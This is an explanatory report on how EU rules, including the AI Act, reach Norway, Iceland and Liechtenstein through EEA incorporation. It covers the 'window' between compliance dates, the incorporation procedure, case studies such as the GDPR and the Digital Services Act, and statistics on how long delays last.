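# Delays in the spread of AI rules between jurisdictions, and the AI deployment they leave uncovered

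## How a rule for AI moves between jurisdictions, and what the gap is

Governments have begun to write laws specifically for artificial intelligence (AI). One jurisdiction (the source jurisdiction) adopts a rule, and its allies or trading partners (the receiving jurisdictions) adopt the same rule, or a version of it, months or years later. During this delay, called the window, a company can lawfully offer an AI system in a receiving jurisdiction without meeting duties that already apply in the source jurisdiction.

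Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, for example, adopt much of the law of the European Union (EU) without being members, but they have not yet adopted the EU's AI Act.

### Three routes

A treaty can require a jurisdiction to adopt its partner's rules. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have such a treaty with the EU. In *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* (2026), the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that continuously adopting EU market law is a prerequisite for taking part in the EU's market.

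A legislature may also copy a foreign law because it wants a similar one. Lawyers call the borrowed law a legal transplant. Political scientists call the wider process policy diffusion, in which one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it. Nobody sets the legislature a deadline, and it can rewrite whatever it dislikes, so the gap may never close.

A rule sometimes has effects abroad without any new law there, because a company that must meet a strict standard in one market finds it easier to apply that standard everywhere. Since the law abroad hasn't changed, the company is free to stop applying the standard there.

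### The European Economic Area and the AI Act

The European Economic Area (EEA) is the single market that the 27 EU states form with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Its founding agreement took effect on 1 January 1994 and guarantees the free movement of goods, services, persons and capital across all 30 countries. According to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), the agreement also covers related fields such as consumer protection and research, but not the customs union, the common trade policy, foreign policy or the euro. The three non-EU countries belong to EFTA and are usually called the EEA EFTA states. Switzerland, EFTA's fourth member, is outside the EEA. A new EU act binds the three states only after the EEA Joint Committee, where they sit with the EU, adopts a decision making the act part of the agreement, a step called incorporation. EU bodies supervise the EU states and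 EFTA bodies supervise the other three, an arrangement known as the two-pillar structure. Four joint bodies, including the Joint Committee, link the two pillars, as the Norwegian Government's *EEA institutions and bodies* (2022) explains.

The AI Act sets duties according to the risk that a use of AI creates. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps to decide who gets a loan, remain lawful, but their providers must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, cybersecurity and monitoring. Transparency duties apply where people might not realise that AI is involved. Bjørberg Estep (2026), in *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt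 etter*, gives the examples of chatbots, whose users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes, which must be clearly labelled. Separate rules, supervised by the Commission's AI Office, cover general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can competently do many different tasks and be built into many products. Under Article 2, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), the Act binds anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, so a Norwegian company that sells to German customers must comply whatever the law is in Norway.

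### Four dates in the life of a law

Adoption is the day the legislature settles the text. Entry into force is the day the text becomes law. For an EU legislative act, this is the date named in the act or, if it names none, the twentieth day after publication, according to the EU's guide to drafting its laws. The compliance date is the day from which those bound by the rule must follow it. The last stage is the first real enforcement, when an authority opens a case, orders a product off the market or imposes a fine.

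These dates can be years apart, often on purpose. The drafting guide gives two reasons for delaying the application of a regulation already in force: new supervisory bodies need time to set themselves up, and the Commission may have to consult those bodies before it adopts detailed measures. Legislators may also defer only some parts of a regulation if they name those parts, as they did with the AI Act, which applies in stages. Under Article 113, the chapter on general-purpose models began to apply before Article 101, which lets the Commission fine the companies that provide them. For a while, then, such a company could break a binding rule without risking that fine.

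"Compliance date" has two easily confused uses in the EEA. EFTA's *EEA Joint Committee Decisions Adopted to Date in 2000* (2000) uses it in the ordinary sense, for the date by which everyone in the EU must comply. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which does for the EEA EFTA states what the Commission does for EU states, uses it for a government's own duty to make a regulation part of national law. The Authority counts that duty from entry into force, even when companies have nothing to do until later. The date that binds companies and other users is the one that matters for AI deployment.

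### The window

The length of the window, W, is the difference between two compliance dates:

**W = compliance date in the receiving jurisdiction − compliance date in the source jurisdiction**

Measuring the gap from adoption dates would be misleading, because a rule creates no difference between two jurisdictions until someone in the source jurisdiction has to follow it. Suppose Country A adopts a law on 1 January 2030 that applies in stages, and Country B takes over the whole law with effect from 1 January 2032. The parts that already apply in A bind companies in B from that day, and the parts due to apply later keep their original dates.

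| Part of the law | Compliance date in A | Compliance date in B | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 1 July 2030 | 1 January 2032 | 18 months |
| Labelling of AI content | 1 January 2031 | 1 January 2032 | 12 months |
| High-risk systems | 1 January 2033 | 1 January 2033 | none |

B adopted the whole law on a single day, but this still produced three different windows, so how far B is behind A depends on the part of the law.

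The EEA generally treats dates as Country B does. According to EFTA's *Guidelines for Drafting Adaptation Texts for JCDs* (2025), a date that has already passed binds the EEA EFTA states from the day the Joint Committee decision (JCD) enters into force, while a date still in the future applies to all 30 countries. If J is the day the decision enters into force and C is the EU compliance date, then W = J − C when J is later, and zero otherwise. The committee can depart from this with an adaptation text, wording that changes how an act applies in the three states. In the guidelines' model text, certain providers of electronic certificates had until 1 July 2017 to file a report in the EU, but have six months from the decision's entry into force to do so in the EEA EFTA states. Such extra time lengthens the window.

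In practice, a window opens for some EU acts and not for others. An EU decision on telecommunications had a compliance date of 12 December 1998, but the Joint Committee's decision on it entered into force on 1 April 2000, leaving a window of more than fifteen months. The EU's regulation on health technology assessment, adopted in December 2021, had a compliance date of 12 January 2025. According to EFTA's list of decisions, the EEA decision entered into force three days before that date, so no window opened.

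The health case bears on a dispute between Brussels and the three states. Norway's foreign ministry says there will always be a backlog because Norway is not an EU member. Euractiv's *Les pays de l'EEE dans le collimateur de Bruxelles pour leur retard* reports the reply that Nicolas von Lingen, who heads the Commission's unit for the EEA countries, gave in September 2026. He said that the EEA Agreement does not mention an inherent delay and that timely takeover is a legal obligation. Some lag after adoption seems unavoidable, since the formal procedure that EFTA (2023) describes normally starts only when the EU publishes an act. But the lag opens a window only if the act applies in the EU before the three states have taken it over. They have time to catch up when the EU leaves three years between adoption and compliance, but von Lingen's standard looks very hard to meet when an act applies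 within weeks of publication.

A few complications affect any attempt to measure W:

- The same act can have different windows in different receiving states. An EEA regulation generally applies in Liechtenstein as soon as the Joint Committee's decision enters into force, whereas Norway and Iceland must first write it into national law.
- An open window has no known length. On 1 July 2031 an observer could say only that B's window for banned practices had lasted twelve months so far. Averages over closed windows leave out the cases still running, which may be among the longest. The Norwegian ministry's backlog is a count of such cases: it covers relevant acts whose EU compliance date has passed and which the Joint Committee has not incorporated, 556 of them after its meeting in June 2026.
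- A window can shrink because the source slows down. If A postponed its labelling duty to 1 January 2032, that window would vanish, yet nobody in B would get the protection any sooner and people in A would wait another year.
- Enforcement can lag further than the law. Suppose A's regulator brings its first case over a banned practice in July 2031, and B's regulator, which still has to hire staff, brings its own in July 2034. The gap in enforcement is then three years, against eighteen months on paper.

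### What "unregulated" means

While the window is open, a receiving jurisdiction lacks the AI-specific rule, but its other laws still apply to AI. Karianne Tung, as Norway's minister for digitalisation, told Bjørberg Estep that the AI Act's delay does not create a free-for-all, because privacy, criminal and copyright law still cover the development and use of AI. Article 2 of the Act leaves the EU's data protection, consumer protection and product safety rules in place, so during a window a jurisdiction is missing only what the Act adds to older law.

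When a country lacks an AI rule, the loss of protection depends on how much its existing law covers the same conduct, which varies a good deal. For example, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to ban apps that make sexual images without consent. Its preamble acknowledges that the same conduct may also break criminal law, so prosecutors in a country without the ban may well be able to charge a person who makes such an image. The ban also covers the company that sells the app, even if the app isn't intended for that purpose, when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has no adequate safeguards against them. Older criminal law is less likely to cover the company.

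Tung also argued that technology-neutral rules, which do not single out any one technology, equip Norway well for new ones. But Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, argued in 2007 that technology-neutral drafting may deal properly with the technologies of its day but does not work once technology changes. The European Commission says existing law falls short in practice because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether, for example, a hiring system treated an applicant unfairly. The applicant may have a right under discrimination law but no way to show that anyone breached it. Tung had to account for a delay and the Commission was defending its own law, so both had an interest in the positions they took. The two positions are still compatible, because older law does apply but does less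 than the missing rule would.

### The pacing problem

People often complain that law lags behind technology, which is a separate delay from the one between jurisdictions. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls it the pacing problem, meaning that technology moves faster than the governance and regulation meant to deal with it. The writer Larry Downes argued in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes Downes and connects the idea to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a government can still steer a technology early on but cannot foresee its harms, and by the time the harms are clear, the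 technology is hard to change.

A window requires two jurisdictions, whereas the pacing problem would exist even if the world had only one government. If L is the time from a technology's arrival to the source's compliance date, people in the source wait L for a rule, and people in the receiving jurisdiction wait L plus the window, W. L is long partly because nobody yet knows what the rule should be. That uncertainty explains much less of W, because by the time W begins, a finished text exists and companies elsewhere are already following it. The delay in W comes mostly from procedure, negotiation and politics.

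The two delays compound each other, because source jurisdictions keep amending their laws to catch up with technology, and receiving jurisdictions then have to adopt each amendment as well as the original law. The EU added its ban on sexual-image apps after such apps were already widely used. A receiving jurisdiction that adopted the original AI Act would still lack that ban.

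## The steps by which EU law comes to bind Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and where they stall

An EU act is not binding in the three EEA EFTA states until national experts, the EFTA Secretariat in Brussels, the European Commission and the Joint Committee have all dealt with it. Some acts must also go through the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, and many need approval from one or more of the three EEA EFTA states' parliaments.

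The procedure is long because neither side will give up control over its own decisions. According to *Institutional challenges for external differentiated integration* (Frommelt, 2020), the EU gives the three states wide access to its policy making but has never given them a vote. The three states insist on separate EEA decisions whenever they can.

### Deciding whether an act belongs in the agreement

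The three states can start work before the EU adopts a law. Their experts sit in the groups that advise the Commission on new proposals. According to EFTA, its Secretariat registers each relevant proposal within a week of publication, an officer checks it for features that could cause problems in the EEA, and national experts have six weeks to respond.

After the EU publishes the final act, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein assess whether it is "EEA-relevant", meaning that it belongs to the single-market law covered by the EEA Agreement, and the Joint Committee makes the final decision. The Commission labels many acts as EEA-relevant, but the label only requires the Secretariat to register them. If the Secretariat's officer thinks a labelled act clearly falls outside the agreement, national experts have four weeks to object to leaving it out.

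It is usually clear whether an EU act falls under the EEA Agreement, but hard cases have become more common. Einarsdóttir, in *Incorporation and Implementation* (2019), traces part of the problem to the EU's Lisbon Treaty, which abolished the formal division between market law and other fields. The EU no longer has a reason to keep them separate, so a single act may now fall partly inside the Agreement and partly outside it. Fredriksen, in *The Relationship between the EU and the EFTA States* (2025), describes the same trend in newer laws that combine market rules with trade policy, industrial policy and economic security.

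His leading example is the EU's carbon border mechanism of 2023, which puts a carbon cost on certain imports. The EU labelled the regulation EEA-relevant, but Norway saw it as customs and trade policy, which the EEA Agreement leaves out. In 2024 the Norwegian government suggested placing the regulation in Protocol 31 as a compromise. That protocol covers cooperation outside the core of the single market. The duty to keep the agreement in step with EU law covers its annexes but not its protocols, so Norway would get the mechanism without promising to adopt whatever the EU later adds to it.

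A state can also persuade the EU that a law is not EEA-relevant. Fredriksen notes that Norway did so with the EU's directive on minimum wages, which it opposed because it prefers to leave pay to unions and employers.

### Expert review and the fast track

Within a week of registering an act, the responsible officer sends it to national experts. Under the standard procedure, the experts have sixteen weeks to return a form on which they state, among other things, whether the act needs an adaptation. Straightforward acts follow a fast track, in which the experts have six weeks to object and silence counts as consent. Urgent food and veterinary acts follow a separate simplified procedure.

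The fast track dates from a revision of EFTA's rules that took effect on 20 October 2014. For the three years before that, the number of overdue acts had been well above its earlier level. For detailed measures that the Commission adopts under an existing law, the Secretariat can save more time by starting the review from a preliminary text, before official publication.

The fast-track procedure saves time partly by reducing consultation. Norway has no formal instruction on how to consult the public about fast-track acts, and EFTA acknowledges that consultation on them will not necessarily be broad. Frommelt concludes that such simplified procedures make the transfer of rules more or less automatic and leave the three states less free to decide for themselves. That loss of freedom seems acceptable for an undisputed technical standard. It would be harder to defend for a law that creates new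 duties or a new regulator, but such a law is unlikely to count as straightforward.

The review is slower in Iceland than it needs to be. If an act requires a change to Icelandic statute, ministries must consult the foreign affairs committee of the parliament, Alþingi, while the experts are working on the form. Norway has no parliamentary consultation at this point. Einarsdóttir reports that the Icelandic rules allowed the committee about two weeks, but that it usually took months. By 2023 the limit was two months, and most consultations took place after the form had gone back to Brussels.

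### Drafting the decision and getting the EU's agreement

The Secretariat then drafts the Joint Committee decision. If no state wants an adaptation, the draft goes straight to a subcommittee of officials for approval. If a state wants one, experts get two weeks to comment on the wording and the subcommittee gets another two. All three states must approve the draft before it goes to the Commission, so an objection from any one of them also delays the other two.

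The next step depends on how much the draft changes the EU act. If it only extends the act to the EEA, the Commission can agree to it on the EU's behalf, and its departments need three weeks on average. If the adaptation goes beyond technical adjustments, it has to go to the Council. The Commission first consults its departments and may send the text back to the three states several times, and this exchange has no deadline. The agreed text then needs the commissioners' approval, translation into every EU language, a check by the Council's lawyers, scrutiny by a working party of member states and a formal vote. The Council stages alone usually take three to five months. A member state can also enter a reservation while it decides its position.

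In difficult cases, the three states may contact the responsible Commission department before they submit anything, so the argument takes place earlier and less formally.

### Adoption and Article 103

The Joint Committee meets six to eight times a year and decides by consensus. About five weeks before each meeting, the Secretariat circulates a list of decisions that look ready. A draft that misses the final cut-off, about two and a half weeks before the meeting, normally waits for the next one. The committee can adopt a decision in writing between meetings only in exceptional cases and if the EU and all three states agree to do so.

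Adoption is the last step only if no state needs its parliament's approval. Under Article 103 of the EEA Agreement, a state can declare that a decision has "constitutional requirements", which normally means the act requires a new or amended statute. The decision then cannot enter into force until every state that declared them has reported its parliament's approval. If any of these reports is still missing after six months, the decision applies provisionally, unless a state declares that provisional application is impossible.

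Approval takes a different form in each country:

- Norway's parliament, the Storting, votes on a resolution and in principle receives the bill that carries out the act at the same time.
- Alþingi gives the resolution two readings, with a round in the foreign affairs committee between them.
- In Liechtenstein the parliament holds a single reading, after which voters have thirty days to call a referendum and the Hereditary Prince has to sign.

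The six-month limit is not always met. As of 15 April 2026, there were 26 decisions still awaiting parliamentary approval after the limit had passed, up from 19 in October 2025 (EEA Joint Committee, 2026).

If everyone meets the deadlines, EFTA's figures suggest that a fast-track act that needs no adaptation and no statute could get through the committee in about three months. An act that needs a substantive adaptation takes about five months to get through expert review and drafting, and another three to five in the Council. If it also needs a statute, the parliaments may take six more months, and the decision then normally enters into force on the first day of the second month after the last notification. The total for such an act is roughly fifteen to eighteen months, not counting the open-ended exchange with the Commission and the wait for a meeting.

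Einarsdóttir points out that the EU now prefers regulations, which can apply within weeks, to directives, which must give member states time to write them into national law. This change removed a grace period that the three states had also used. A demanding regulation will almost certainly apply in the EU before it binds them, unless it defers its own application by a year or more.

### National law

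Even a decision that is in force may not affect companies in Norway and Iceland until it is implemented in national law. Liechtenstein applies most regulations without national legislation, but it still has to legislate for directives, regulations that contradict its existing statutes, and what officials call "limping" regulations, some of whose provisions need national rules to work. Translation can cause delays in Iceland, where an act cannot enter into force until its Icelandic text has been published. Norway can bring an act into force without waiting for an official translation.

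A government that falls behind at this stage is breaching the EEA Agreement, but its citizens can do less about it than citizens in the EU. If an EU member state misses the deadline for a directive, individuals can often rely on the directive against the state in court. The EFTA Court ruled in 2002 that the EEA Agreement does not require this. A Norwegian or Icelander who would benefit from an unimplemented rule has to wait for the legislature to act, or for the EFTA Surveillance Authority to take the government to court.

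A country that fails to block an EU law in Brussels can also resist it when implementing it at home. Iceland opposed a directive on veterinary checks that would allow imports of raw meat. It eventually accepted the directive but implemented it incorrectly, as the EFTA Court later found.

### What the EU can do under Article 102

Article 102 of the agreement requires the Joint Committee to incorporate acts as close as possible to their adoption in the EU, "with a view to permitting a simultaneous application". This wording supports the complaint by the Commission's von Lingen that the treaty contains no built-in delay. But Einarsdóttir writes that the parties know they cannot eliminate the lag, and that many would regard six to nine months as normal.

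The article also sets out what happens if the committee cannot agree. The committee must look for a solution acceptable to both sides, which may include recognising the three states' own law as equivalent. It has six months from referral, or until the act enters into force in the EU if that is later. If it finds no solution, the part of the annex that the new act affects is provisionally suspended after a further six months, unless the committee decides otherwise. The three states would then lose their market access in that field, which could harm them far more than the disputed act would. People and companies keep the rights they have already acquired.

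Iceland and Liechtenstein thought that parts of the 2004 directive on the rights of EU citizens to move and live in other member states fell outside the EEA agreement, but the EU wanted all of it incorporated. A Commission official, asked later how the EU had judged such cases, said, "It is relevant because we say it is relevant". After three years of discussion, the EU started the Article 102 procedure, which put the agreement's provisions on free movement of people at risk of suspension, and Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein agreed to incorporate the directive.

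Each state formally has a veto, but Einarsdóttir reported in 2019 that none had ever used it. Delaying an act has much milder consequences than vetoing it. The citizens' rights case suggests that the six-month time limit puts little pressure on anyone until the EU invokes it, and that until then a government can keep an unwelcome act in discussion without refusing it. Frommelt found that the three states have gained a surprising amount of freedom by deliberately delaying politically sensitive acts. According to Euractiv, the Commission warned in September 2026 that the EU would not tolerate stalling, a few weeks after Iceland had voted against resuming talks on EU membership.

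### Six laws and their dates

| Law | EU adoption | EU compliance date | Incorporation | National effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations creating the EU financial supervisory authorities | November 2010 | January 2011 | 30 September 2016 (first part) | Late 2016 in Norway |
| General Data Protection Regulation | 27 April 2016 | 25 May 2018 | 6 July 2018 | 20 July 2018 |
| First network security directive | 6 July 2016 | 10 May 2018 | 3 February 2023 | Decision in force 1 August 2024; Norwegian act in force 1 October 2025 |
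| Data Governance Act | 30 May 2022 | 24 September 2023 | Late 2025 | Norwegian act passed in 2026 |
| Digital Services Act | 19 October 2022 | 17 February 2024 for most platforms | Still under negotiation in August 2026 | None |
| Crypto-assets regulation | 31 May 2023 | 30 June 2024 for stablecoins, 30 December 2024 for the rest | By mid-2025 | 1 July 2025 in Norway |

The shortest of these windows lasted eight weeks. The longest, for network security in Norway, lasted more than seven years.

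### When an EU body receives the power to decide

The two-pillar structure was easy to maintain while EU law mostly imposed duties on national authorities. It became difficult when the EU began creating agencies that could issue binding decisions themselves, because accepting such a decision means letting a foreign body exercise public power in Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein.

The classic case is the three financial supervisory authorities that the EU set up after the 2008 banking crisis, for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets. They could issue decisions binding on national supervisors and, in some situations, on financial companies. Iceland's constitution has no clause that permits a transfer of power to an international organisation. Lawyers there had come to accept an unwritten rule allowing limited and well-defined transfers, but two professors whom the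 government consulted concluded in April 2012 that the authorities' powers went beyond it. Article 115 of Norway's constitution allows a transfer by a three-fourths majority in the Storting, but only to organisations that Norway belongs to, and Norway was not a member of the new authorities.

On 14 October 2014, the finance ministers agreed that the EFTA Surveillance Authority would take binding decisions for the three EFTA states, based on drafts from the EU authority concerned. Because Norway belongs to the EFTA body, the Storting could use Article 115. The three states kept the two pillars in legal form but gave up much of their substance, since in practice the EU authority writes the first version of every decision.

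The delay continued after the settlement. Icelandic lawyers disagreed about whether even the adapted version was constitutional, and Alþingi consented only on 23 September 2016. The Joint Committee adopted the first decisions a week later. By then 178 acts on financial supervision had been waiting, since most of them depended on the authorities in some way. Einarsdóttir compares this with a total backlog of 418 to 550 acts in the preceding years, so a single constitutional problem accounted for perhaps a third of the backlog or more.

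Later laws could reuse the arrangement. The crypto-assets regulation gives the European Banking Authority a direct role in supervising issuers of the most important stablecoins, which are crypto-assets meant to hold a steady value. The three states again gave that role to the EFTA Surveillance Authority. The regulation came into force in Norway six months after it applied in full in the EU and twelve months after its stablecoin rules applied there. More detailed rules are following at a similar pace. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) incorporated one technical standard under the regulation on 6 February 2026, just over nine months after the Commission adopted it.

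Incorporation can still be slow when a model for handling the powers involved already exists. In December 2019 the EU revised the three authorities' founding regulations and extended some of their powers. The Joint Committee incorporated that revision more than six years later, by Decision 88/2026.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) came to bind the three states without years of delay, even though it also created an EU body with binding powers. That body, the European Data Protection Board, settles disputes between national data protection authorities. The three states accepted that its decisions would bind their own authorities, and took non-voting seats on it. They probably found this easier to accept because the decisions go to public authorities rather than directly to companies.

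### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to act against illegal content and to protect children who use their services, among other duties. National authorities supervise most platforms, and the European Commission supervises the largest. The Commission's *Notification 2026/9007/NO* (2026), a letter to the EFTA Surveillance Authority dated 7 August, confirms that the Act was not yet part of the EEA Agreement and did not apply in Norway. By then, the Act had applied in the EU but not in Norway for about two and a half years.

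Norway's own preparations were well advanced by then. The law firm Schjødt reported that the Norwegian government had put a bill out for consultation from 2 July to 1 October 2025 and wanted the Act to apply from summer 2026. But there was still no agreement on who would enforce it. Digi.no's *Håndheving av aldersgrense i sosiale medier gir regjeringen hodepine* (2026) reports that on 19 August Norway was still negotiating with the EU over both this Act and the Digital Markets Act, which the Commission also enforces. Tung, the digitalisation minister, found it hard to say how long the negotiations would take.

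Tung overstated the novelty in calling it completely new for EU law to give the Commission power to enforce rules against private companies, and in describing the talks as pioneering work for the EEA. The Commission has fined companies under competition law for decades, and the EEA Agreement has always divided those cases between the Commission and the EFTA Surveillance Authority. The financial settlement is a second precedent. However, nobody had yet worked out an arrangement for large online platforms. They operate in all thirty countries at once, so a separate EFTA decision about the same service could contradict the Commission's or merely copy it.

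The Norwegian government wants to keep children off social media until the year they turn 16, and it intended to rely on the Digital Services Act to make platforms check ages. Until the Act applies in Norway, the planned Norwegian law would only recommend age checks, with no penalties for platforms that ignore it. Once the Act applies, the Norwegian communications authority could refer a company to the Commission or to the regulator in the country where the company is based, and the company could eventually be fined up to 6 percent of its annual turnover.

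Norway cannot simply write the duty into its own law in the meantime. It has already adopted the EU's electronic commerce directive of 2000, under which online services answer mainly to the country where they are established. The directive allows exceptions for measures against a particular service, but the Commission explains in its letter that general rules for a whole category of services do not qualify. If the Norwegian law imposed duties on platforms wherever in the EEA they are based, it would breach the directive. A delay can therefore leave a receiving state worse placed than a country with no treaty at all, because the older EU law it has adopted limits what it can do on its own while the newer law is delayed.

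### Political dispute

The Digital Services Act also has opponents in the Storting. Maren Grøthe of the Centre Party, which is generally critical of transferring power to the EU, told the news agency NTB that Norway should keep the ability to control technology companies itself. She also said children were losing out while Norway waited for slow EU bureaucracy. NTB's reporter pointed out that the EU had adopted the Act in 2022.

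A dispute of this kind over energy law reached Norway's Supreme Court. The EU's third package of energy-market laws, which set up an agency for cooperation between energy regulators, became part of the EEA Agreement in 2017. The agency has limited powers over national authorities, but the debate about sovereignty was fierce. The campaign group Nei til EU ("No to the EU") sued, arguing that the Storting, Norway's parliament, should have needed a three-fourths majority. All seventeen Supreme Court judges who heard the case found that the transfer of power was of limited significance, so an ordinary majority had been enough.

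By then electricity prices had risen sharply. Fredriksen writes that the debate left much of the Norwegian public wrongly believing that the agency was to blame, and that this completely derailed the fourth package, which the EU adopted in 2019. He finds no basis for claiming that the package would affect Norwegian prices. Its main acts were still on the Joint Committee's list of unresolved issues in May 2026, along with a regulation on genetically modified food that the EU adopted in 2003. Winning the legal argument did not remove the political obstacle, and an act can apparently remain unresolved indefinitely unless the EU invokes Article 102.

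### Preparation and capacity

The EU adopted the GDPR and the first network security directive within three months of each other in 2016, and both applied from May 2018, so Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein had about two years to prepare for each. The GDPR became binding on them eight weeks after the May 2018 date, while the directive took more than six years.

Early preparation helped the GDPR take effect quickly in the three states. Norway's new data protection statute dates from 15 June 2018, three weeks before the Joint Committee adopted its decision, and the regulation took effect two weeks after that decision. The three states also had a strong commercial reason to hurry, because the regulation restricts sending personal data out of the area where it applies. A long gap would have made it harder for their companies to handle data from EU customers.

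The network security directive offered companies no comparable benefit. It requires operators of essential services, such as energy and transport, to manage security risks and report serious incidents. Nearly five years passed between the EU compliance date and the Joint Committee's decision. The two-pillar problem does not obviously explain the delay, because the directive left supervision to national authorities. Norway and Liechtenstein then declared constitutional requirements and met them only on 25 June 2024, almost eleven months after the six-month period had ended. The decision entered into force on 1 August, and Norway's own act followed fourteen months later.

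The Data Governance Act, which regulates services that help companies and public bodies share data, looks like a milder case of the same kind. National authorities supervise these services too, and the act caused no public dispute on the scale of the one over energy. The Joint Committee still adopted Decision 307/2025 more than two years after the compliance date, and the Norwegian statute came only in 2026. Ordinary workload is a plausible reason in both cases, though hard to prove. A handful of ministry experts may be responsible for a whole field of law, and they can easily put off an act that nobody opposes or urgently needs. Iceland, with a population of about 340,000 when Einarsdóttir wrote, has to assess and translate much the same acts as Norway.

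The EU adopted a replacement for the network security directive in December 2022, before the Joint Committee had incorporated the original, and repealed the original from 18 October 2024. Norwegian operators became subject to the original directive's rules almost a year after the repeal took effect.

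## What the incorporation records show about delay

The General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act are unusual laws, so their histories are a poor guide to how long an ordinary act takes to incorporate. The Joint Committee has recently incorporated more than 500 acts a year, most of them on matters such as feed additives and pesticide residues. In records of thousands of acts, delay is normal and usually lasts months, though for a minority of acts it lasts years.

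### Two decades of EU acts

Frommelt's doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, *In Search of Effective Differentiated Integration* (2017), contains the fullest data. Frommelt checked whether each of more than 50,000 EU acts was relevant to the EEA, whether the Joint Committee had incorporated it, and on what terms. Frommelt told the Liechtenstein Institute (2018) that incorporation took 330 days on average between 1994 and 2016, instead of the 180 days the EEA Agreement provides for.

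The 180-day benchmark is open to dispute. Articles 102 and 103 of the EEA Agreement contain six-month periods, but these concern disputed acts and parliamentary approval. Einarsdóttir finds no fixed rule on the length of a delay. She regards a delay of less than a year as acceptable and thinks a longer one seriously harms the agreement's aim of the same law across the EEA.

Frommelt also compared compliance dates in the EU and the EEA EFTA states for 4,573 directives and regulations from 1994 to 2015. This comparison comes closest to measuring the window.

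| Delay after the EU compliance date | Share of acts | Share with a longer delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 83% |
| 1–30 days | 2% | 81% |
| 31–180 days | 22% | 59% |
| 181–360 days | 25% | 34% |
| 361–540 days | 11% | 23% |
| 541–720 days | 7% | 16% |
| 721–900 days | 4% | 12% |
| 901–1,080 days | 4% | 8% |
| More than 1,080 days | 8% | – |

(The shares add up to 99 percent because of rounding.)

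Only about one act in six applied on the same date everywhere. Fifty-nine percent of the acts were late by the 180-day benchmark, and about a third were late by Einarsdóttir's more generous standard. One act in twelve took roughly three years or more.

Frommelt used only the first compliance date of each act. When a law applies in stages, the earliest stage usually has the longest window, so the table overstates the delay for later stages. The table also covers only acts that the committee had already incorporated, so it understates delay by leaving out windows that were still open at the end of the period.

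### Mean, median and the starting date

A few very long delays can raise the mean a great deal while barely changing the median. The median delay in the table is between 181 and 360 days, or roughly 250 days if the delays are evenly distributed within that band. On the same assumption, the mean is at least 345 days, which is its value if every act in the last band was only 1,081 days late.

The median delay is the better guide to when a typical act will arrive. The mean delay is more useful for judging the total time people spend without the rules, because one act that is ten years late adds as much to that total as twenty acts that are six months late.

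Any such figure also depends, sometimes heavily, on the starting date, and the interview does not give the event from which Frommelt counted the 330 days. Incorporation of the regulation on health technology assessment came more than three years after its adoption, but was not late relative to the EU compliance date. The 330-day average is therefore evidence that the procedure is slow, but it does not measure the window.

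### Reading a survival curve

Frommelt also presented the data as survival curves, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. Each curve shows the share of acts that the committee has not yet incorporated after a given number of days. It starts at 100 percent and falls with each incorporation, steeply when many acts are incorporated at about the same age and slowly when few are. The median is the day on which the curve reaches 50 percent.

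The usual way of calculating such a curve can make use of cases that are still open. On each day when an incorporation takes place, the researcher divides the number of acts incorporated that day, *d*, by the number still waiting and under observation just before it, *n*. The share still waiting after several such days is

**S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × (1 − d₃/n₃) × …**

Suppose a study follows ten acts. The committee incorporates four of them on day 100, so S falls to 0.6. Three others are recent, and the study ends when they have been waiting 200 days. That leaves three acts under observation. The committee incorporates one of these on day 300, and S falls to 0.6 × 2/3, or 0.4. The median is therefore 300 days. A researcher who dropped the three recent acts would have seven acts, four of them incorporated by day 100, and would report a median of 100 days.

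Frommelt drew separate curves for acts with special institutional requirements and those without them. The committee took 280 days to incorporate half of the acts without such requirements and 904 days, about two and a half years, to incorporate half of the acts with them.

### What slows an act down

The special requirements mostly come from EU bodies with binding powers, such as the financial supervisory authorities. Frommelt explained to the Liechtenstein Institute that negotiators have to find a separate solution for each one. This matters for the AI Act because the Act gives the Commission direct powers over companies.

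Frommelt tested many possible causes of delay and found that most had a statistically significant effect. Acts took longer to incorporate if they fitted poorly with the EEA's institutions, lay near or beyond the limits of the agreement's subject matter, or were politically controversial. The two survival curves do not separate these causes. An act that creates a powerful EU agency is also more likely to cause a political dispute, so institutional design probably does not explain all of the 624-day difference between the medians.

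Delay also varies by field. In *The EEA Agreement*, Frommelt (2019) compared the basic EU directives and regulations in force at the end of 2015 with those in the EEA Agreement. The committee had incorporated 46 percent of the acts on establishment and services, which include banking and insurance, and about the same share was still pending. In energy, it had incorporated 45 percent, and another 27 percent were pending. In transport, the figures were 86 and 8 percent. Much of the apparently permanent difference between EU and EEA law in finance was therefore due to delay.

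### Where the time went

Figures from before the 2014 reform suggest that the three EEA EFTA states were responsible for most of the delay. *EEA EFTA procedures for the incorporation of EU acts* (Cornu and Riegels, 2014) reported that over the previous five years, an act took an average of 16.8 months from publication in the EU's Official Journal to entry into force under the EEA Agreement. The states' own rules gave them ten weeks to send the EU a draft decision, or fifteen if the act needed adaptation, but they took 54 weeks on average. If the two averages cover broadly the same acts, about three-quarters of the time passed before the EU received a draft.

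The EFTA Secretariat's data from September 2013 also show how often each state met its deadlines:

| Step | Iceland | Liechtenstein | Norway | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts return the assessment form within six weeks | 29% | 27% | 18% | 5% |
| Experts clear the draft decision within two weeks | 45% | 42% | 40% | 17% |
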